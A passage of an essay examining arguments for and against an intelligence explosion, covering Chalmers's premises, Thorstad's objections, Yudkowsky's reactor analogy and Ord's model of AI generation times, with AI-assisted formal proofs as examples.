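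An agent can use the statement of an earlier theorem without reading its proof, which lets many agents work at once. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build a platform on this principle for Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The platform keeps a shared tree of statements and records which depend on which. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes another project, at Axiom, in which the agents found many of their own tasks within a loose hierarchy.

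A much smaller program can then check the whole proof. Lean does this with a short piece of code called the kernel, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as applying basic logical axioms to make sure there are no gaps. In November 2026, Lean's checker confirmed a roughly 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Dividing the original work among so many people had left mistakes that nobody noticed. The project found 34 significant departures from the published proof, as well as many minor errors. The most serious departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, whose 1986 proof relied on a false claim. The agents worked with group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that closed the gap.

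Mathematics suits this kind of teamwork because a theorem states exactly what others can rely on, and the kernel checks whether each proof is valid. Nobody can yet specify a part of a mind so precisely, especially something like good judgement. The agents also had a human proof to follow, although parts of it were wrong.

### Civilisation as the thing that improves

Chiang accepts that human civilisation has improved its own abilities, though he doubts that individual minds can. He argues in his New Yorker essay that people born ten thousand years ago could learn as well as people born today, but lacked the technology that later generations built up, including cognitive tools such as better ways to write numbers. Multiplying 47 by 36 takes a few lines in Arabic numerals, while multiplying XLVII by XXXVI is much harder. Chiang doesn't think better numerals make a person more intelligent, just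 as having a wrench doesn't make someone stronger than a person with pliers.

Chiang infers that one human-level AI wouldn't start an intelligence explosion, because progress needs a large population. He reasons that only about one person in several thousand gets a PhD in physics, so developers might have to create several thousand human-level AIs to get one physicist. This comparison is weak for software, because developers can copy an AI that is good at physics as often as their computers allow.

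In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, which also includes a body, an environment and a culture. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities. He thought most of our intelligence is in our civilisation rather than our brains. No individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own, and he saw no reason to expect an individual AI to do so.

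Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that most of those possible problems have no pattern at all, unlike the problems we meet in the real world. He illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule estimates the chance of another head as

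(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151/227, or about 67%. The rule works for a coin with any fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 73%. But it can't detect that heads and tails are strictly alternating, which a person would soon see. So in a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others, and an AI's could be more general than ours.

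Yudkowsky replied to the argument about isolated children that humans evolved with children growing up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for genes to supply everything a child needed. A designer might still find another way to supply what other people provide. He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, without seeing a human game, took only days to surpass the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many generations.

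AlphaGo Zero could learn everything it needed from the rules of Go, but much of what civilisation knows, such as the side effects of a drug, came from contact with the world. Yudkowsky's better argument is that civilisation also taught itself, without outside help. This concedes part of Chollet's case, because the learner was a civilisation, not a single mind. Yudkowsky would not mind, as he thinks it makes little difference whether we describe a system as "a hundred agents or a single agency" if it pursues goals coherently. Language models also don't learn in isolation, because their training text contains a large part of human culture.

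Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, holds a similar view of intelligence but reaches a different conclusion. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, he argued that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the outside world, so a closed machine could not become superhuman on its own. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the Global Brain. This idea is close to Vinge's second route. His argument is a good objection to the idea of an AI improving itself in isolation, but AI agents that search the internet, run experiments and work with people are already part of such a network.

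### Does a group escape the chain claim?

A sceptic could restate the chain claim for groups by arguing that a group must understand itself to improve itself, and that no group can hold a complete model of itself. The second part is true, by the counting argument, if the model has to cover every state the group might be in.

Human civilisation has become larger and more capable over thousands of years without a complete model of itself. Merchants who adopted Arabic numerals, for example, wanted to do their accounts more easily, and they didn't need a theory of the society they were changing. If a civilisation counts as a mind, then a mind can become larger and more capable without fully understanding itself. If it doesn't, a singularity could come from groups, without any series of minds that understand themselves.

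The sceptic could reply that somebody understood each improvement, even if nobody understood the whole. This is a reasonable requirement, but it is far weaker than the original one, and groups don't always meet it. In November 2026 a committee of five physicists approved an OpenAI model's proof of one part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. They needed to understand the problem well enough to check that the Lean code expressed it correctly, but they could leave the steps of the proof to the checker. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

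A group that redesigns minds has no such checker for most of its work. It can test each member separately and still miss a fault in how they divide tasks or use one another's results. The false claim about groups survived for 40 years among experts who were trying to be rigorous. A group of AIs that changed itself every few weeks could make many changes that relied on a similar mistake before anyone found it.

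## If every step succeeds, does growth become explosive?

Even if no hidden mistake stops the series, and every machine or group of machines builds a successor more capable than itself, the resulting growth might still be small or slow. If each gain is smaller than the last, even an endless series of improvements can add up to very little, and if each one takes a century, people will easily keep up. Premise 4 of the chain claim is that a singularity needs many steps, but the size and speed of the steps matter as much as their number.

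### Chalmers's argument

Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine was better than people at design. In 2010 Chalmers split this argument into premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where it went wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

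1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise makes an exception for "defeaters", which are things that stop people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. A defeater could be a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to continue. Chalmers thinks the last kind is the most likely.

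He gives two main reasons for premise 1. The first is that the brain seems to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

Premise 2 relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate simulation of a person is still only as intelligent as that person. Machine learning is a better candidate, because if a learning program produces a human-level AI, its developers can probably improve the program or train it for longer.

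Premise 3 depends on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 such steps, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the series.

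Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some kind of machine that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. The thesis could also be about programming ability instead of intelligence, if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still, and if other abilities that people care about improve along with it.

None of the premises is about self-understanding. Someone has to know how to extend a method, but this can involve changing a training program without knowing what the trained system has learned. Still, if designers do have to understand their successors, and successors become harder to understand, more intelligent machines might not be proportionately better designers.

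The AI researcher Igor Aleksander made the stronger claim that nobody can design a machine more intelligent than people without complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied in 2012 that a brute-force simulation of a brain could produce human-level AI without much theory, and that evolution or machine learning could reach intelligence in a way quite different from humans. The simulation argument is weak, because Aleksander's claim was about machines more intelligent than people, and Chalmers had already granted that brain simulation alone might not lead to them. The argument from evolution and machine learning is better, because developers have since trained very capable language models without anything like a complete theory of their own minds.

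### Gains that shrink

Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, objected that a series of ever more intelligent machines can approach a limit. If the first successor gains 1 unit of intelligence, the second half a unit, the third a quarter and so on, the total gain after ten successors is about 1.998 units, and it never reaches 2. Chalmers had considered a similar case, in which gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on never compound to more than about 21%.

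Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition under which a machine counts as the next member of the series only if it exceeds its designer by at least a fixed amount, δ. Steps of a fixed minimum size will eventually pass any level. This answers the formal point, but a definition can't guarantee that anyone can build the next machine. The remaining disagreement is therefore about the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers calls the key issue. He was disappointed that none of the 26 published responses to his article concentrated on it.

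Shrinking gains can still add up without limit. The total of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually passes any number, but very slowly. It passes 2 at step 4 but doesn't pass 10 until step 12,367.

Whether gains shrink can also depend on how people measure them, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose a machine gets half its tasks wrong, its successor a quarter, and the next an eighth. Their scores are 50%, 75% and 87.5%, so the gains halve each time, as in McDermott's series. But if we measure reliability by the number of tasks per mistake, it doubles each time, from two to four to eight. Chalmers knew that a change of scale could make his argument succeed or fail. He restricted it to measures that roughly match ordinary judgements of intelligence, which is reasonable but leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

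Even if machines couldn't become much more intelligent than people, they could become faster and more numerous. Chalmers imagines a machine that does in one second what hundreds of brilliant people on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Such a machine could come from better chips and more copies, without a long series of redesigned minds.

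### IQ, compilers and teachers

Chiang doubts that intelligence feeds back on itself at all. Chiang illustrates this with IQ, since believers in an intelligence explosion assume that a single number can usefully represent intelligence. If people could improve their own intelligence recursively, someone with an IQ of 100 would know how to raise it to 120, and could then work out the next increase. This ability might appear only at a much higher IQ, such as 300, but according to a summary of the essay, Chiang sees no proof that the process would be recursive even then.

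Human experience gives this objection some support. People with IQs of 160 have not found a reliable way to raise an adult's IQ from 100 to 120, although on Chiang's picture this should be easy for them. But the difficulty may come more from brains than from intelligence itself. Programmers routinely copy software, change one part of the copy and compare the two versions the next day, but nobody can do this with a brain.

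Chiang also uses the example of a compiler that compiles its own source code, which makes it faster but no better at translating. Yampolskiy suggests that a compiler might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second and soon nothing, or about 24% in all. An AI that does research on compilers could invent a better way to translate, so the example shows only that a program working on itself isn't enough for recursive self-improvement.

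A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks proposed a parody of Good's argument. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Almost nobody expects this. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the limits of the brain would eventually reduce the gains. AI design may be different because a designer can change the machine's capacity as well as what it has learned, but this needs separate evidence.

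### When understanding gets harder

The proportionality thesis might fail if a system loses its understanding of itself as it improves, which is the worry behind Yampolskiy's Munchausen obstacle. Yampolskiy suggests that the intelligence a system needs to understand itself may grow exponentially as the system becomes more complex.

An example with invented numbers shows how the obstacle could stop a chain. A machine starts with an ability of 100, and understanding its own design takes an ability of 1. Each successor has twice the ability of its predecessor, but its design takes three times as much ability to understand.

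| Successor | Ability | Ability needed to understand its design |
|---|---|---|
| None (the first machine) | 100 | 1 |
| 4th | 1,600 | 81 |
| 8th | 25,600 | 6,561 |
| 11th | 204,800 | 177,147 |
| 12th | 409,600 | 531,441 |

The chain of machines that understand themselves ends with the eleventh successor, which has 2,048 times the original ability. It could still build a twelfth, but the twelfth wouldn't understand its own design and so couldn't build a thirteenth. If each machine also had to understand its successor's design before building it, the series would end with the ninth successor, at 512 times the original ability.

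The obstacle is real in this example, but the chain still continues for many steps. The result depends heavily on the starting point and on how fast the difficulty grows. If understanding the first machine took an ability of 50 instead of 1, only one successor would understand itself. If the difficulty only doubled each time, the chain would never stop. In real systems, the difficulty may not grow smoothly. A new design can be easier to understand than the one it replaces, especially if its designer wants it to be.

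### Does the evidence support explosive growth?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, but denies that there is good evidence they would then become many times more intelligent at an accelerating rate.

Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in what people design, and compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invented nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show that greater intelligence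 brings greater design ability. These are good criticisms, because the example is too weak to support a rule that must hold for dozens of generations.

Thorstad then gives five reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive.

The first is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Growth has to be fast and stay fast while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude. A 1960 model fitted to the accelerating growth of world population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. It has instead reached a little over eight billion, and its growth has slowed. METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace of improvement is some evidence of acceleration in AI, but it covers only a short period.

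Second, good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end of that period it took 18 times as much research to keep up the pace. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject being researched.

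The best reply is that AI research could supply its own extra workers. If a better algorithm lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, their number grows with each discovery. Ord sets out an economic model of this kind, in which

percentage growth rate ∝ A^(λ − β).

A is the efficiency of the AI researchers, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.7, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 23% when β is 0.4 but cuts it by about 13% when β is 0.9. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, though this makes acceleration more difficult. These values are only illustrative, and economists would have to measure the real ones.

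Third, a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If developers can't speed up a tenth of the work, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that an intelligent system would look for ways around an obstacle. It might sometimes find one, but not always, since a chip factory takes time to build. Even so, a tenfold limit would allow a decade of progress each year, which Ord thinks could be dangerous even if growth never became explosive.

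Fourth, machines need energy, materials and money, and they are bound by the laws of physics. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Nobody in the debate seriously denies that there are limits, but Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had brought human brains close to them, so machines might improve a great deal before reaching them.

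Fifth, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad also cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains.

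Ord has a partial reply to this, at least for chess and Go. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a gain of 200 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 3.2. A program that gains 200 points every year is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right one. The reply weakens Thorstad's evidence but provides none for an explosion, because proponents still have to show that their preferred measure tracks the ability to design better machines.

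Together, the five reasons make it risky to assume that growth will be explosive. They don't imply a low limit on growth, and Thorstad doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible.

### Returns on reinvestment

A more useful question is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky calls this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its intelligence to find better algorithms or get more and faster computers, then use the extra intelligence to do the same again.

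Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away unless another source keeps adding neutrons, and if k is above 1, it grows exponentially. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006 by slowly pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons. The number of neutrons then doubled about every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

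Yudkowsky describes three views of AI in these terms:

- **Fizzle (k below 1):** Each gain takes exponentially more work than the last, so self-improvement soon peters out.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1):** AI gradually speeds up the economy and research, much as earlier inventions did. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the world economy might eventually double every month to every year.
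- **Explosion (k far above 1):** An AI quickly reinvests its gains in better software and more computers, and leaves people far behind.

In McDermott's series, k is 1/2 because each gain leads to another half its size. The total gain is 1/(1 − k) times the first gain, or twice the first gain in this case. It would be 10 times the first gain if k were 0.9, and 100 times if k were 0.99. A fizzle can therefore produce quite a large total gain if k is close to 1 and the first gain is large.

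Yudkowsky favours the third view, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements to the brain don't seem to have become exponentially harder. People have since invented farming, science and computers, even though they couldn't use the gains to give themselves bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. Yudkowsky admits that the evolutionary comparison is "incredibly oversimplified". It may also be a poor guide to engineering, because changes that were easy for evolution might be hard for a designer, and vice versa.

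Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance when his reactor would start. Nobody can make that calculation for AI, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim to. He wanted researchers to write down precise models of the returns and test them against history.

### Generation time

The reactor also shows that k alone doesn't determine the speed of growth. With a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles after about 1,155 generations. This took two minutes in Fermi's reactor because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without those delayed neutrons, a reactor with the same k would have doubled its output every tenth of a second.

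Generation time is the main subject of Ord's paper, published in August 2026. Economists often model recursive self-improvement with the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ,

where A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and k and r are constants. (This k isn't the same as the reactor's.) If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, ability heads towards infinity at a definite date, so its graph has a vertical asymptote. In this model, any growth of this kind that is faster than exponential must become infinite.

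The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In reality, an AI has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can contribute. Ord therefore uses a model with separate steps. Let Tₙ be the time that generation n takes and ΔAₙ the ability it adds. Ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, and
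- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The first condition requires the generation time to approach zero quickly. Otherwise the series can complete only a finite number of steps by any given date, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. Four examples, each starting with an ability of 10, show how the conditions work together.

| Years per generation | Change in ability each time | Result |
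|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Squares | About 10¹⁰²⁴ after ten years, but finite on every date |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Doubles | 12,366 doublings in ten years, but finite on every date |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Rises by 1 | Infinite after two years |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Rises by 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, … | Never passes 12 |

The third series is the only one that becomes infinite, but it is much less impressive than the first for almost all of the two years. One second before the end, it has completed 25 generations and its ability is only 35. The fourth combines McDermott's shrinking gains with shrinking generation times. It completes infinitely many generations in two years but gains less than 2 points.

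In the first series, ability grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite, a kind of growth that Ord thinks people have neglected. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but in this series the doubling time keeps falling and averages about five hours by the tenth year. The computer scientist Ed Felten had argued that a literal singularity needs the doubling time to fall to zero (*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*). Ord's result shows that even a doubling time that shrinks towards zero isn't enough if the generation time stays fixed.

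A less extreme example is an ability that grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. After a year it is about 310 times its starting value, compared with about three times for steady growth of 10% a month. It never becomes infinite, though someone who fitted the standard equation to the first few months might predict that it would at a definite date.

In continuous models, this kind of growth is possible only under rather special conditions, such as dA/dt = A log A, where the logarithm of ability grows exponentially. In Ord's model with separate steps, it is the normal result whenever greater ability brings more than proportionately greater gains and each generation takes at least some minimum time.

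Ord thinks the generation time almost certainly has a minimum. An AI agent can rewrite the code around its own language model in seconds, but the gains would probably run out if nothing else changed. Training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore expects growth to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, settle at a fast exponential rate when the generation time can't fall any further, and finally level off. If each generation doubled ability and the generation time fell from a year to a month, the growth rate would rise from twofold a year to about 4,000-fold a year.

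These results make a literal singularity look unlikely. Thorstad describes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Only the last three days or so would require infinitely many generations, and the thousandfold increase before then would be alarming even if growth stopped there.

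Measurements can't show whether growth will become infinite, because both of Ord's conditions apply to an entire infinite series. A developer could see generation times halve repeatedly for years and then stop falling. Ord suggests that governments require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether one of the conditions for explosive growth was getting closer to being met.

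### How many steps, and how fast?

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite. In the core sense, which he prefers, machines become vastly more intelligent than people through the process Good described. In the loose sense, technology changes faster and faster, with unpredictable consequences.

A singularity in the strict sense requires an endless series of steps, which Chalmers accepts the laws of physics probably rule out. The loose sense requires no particular number of steps, and technological progress might speed up without any machine designing its own successor.

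The core sense is in between. The number of steps depends on how much more intelligent the machines must become and how much intelligence each generation adds.

| Gain per generation | Generations for a 100-fold increase | Generations for a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 10 |
| 10% | 49 | 73 |
| 1% | 463 | 695 |

These figures assume that the gains don't shrink. If the series stopped after 11 generations, as in the toy case, gains of 100% would take it past both levels, but gains of 10% would not triple the original ability. Chalmers's own standard, the distance between a mouse and the most intelligent person, is hard to convert into steps because no agreed scale covers both.

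People also disagree about how fast growth must be. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that intelligence doubling every two years would take 20. He thinks exponential growth is often too slow to count as an intelligence explosion, whereas Loosemore and Goertzel would accept an increase that took a century. Vinge's idea that events would outrun human understanding depends on both how fast machines improve and how fast people can adapt.

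The 11 generations in the toy case would take 55 years at five years each, or 11 months at one month each. The final machine would be equally capable either way, but on the slower schedule people would have years to test each machine before it built the next.
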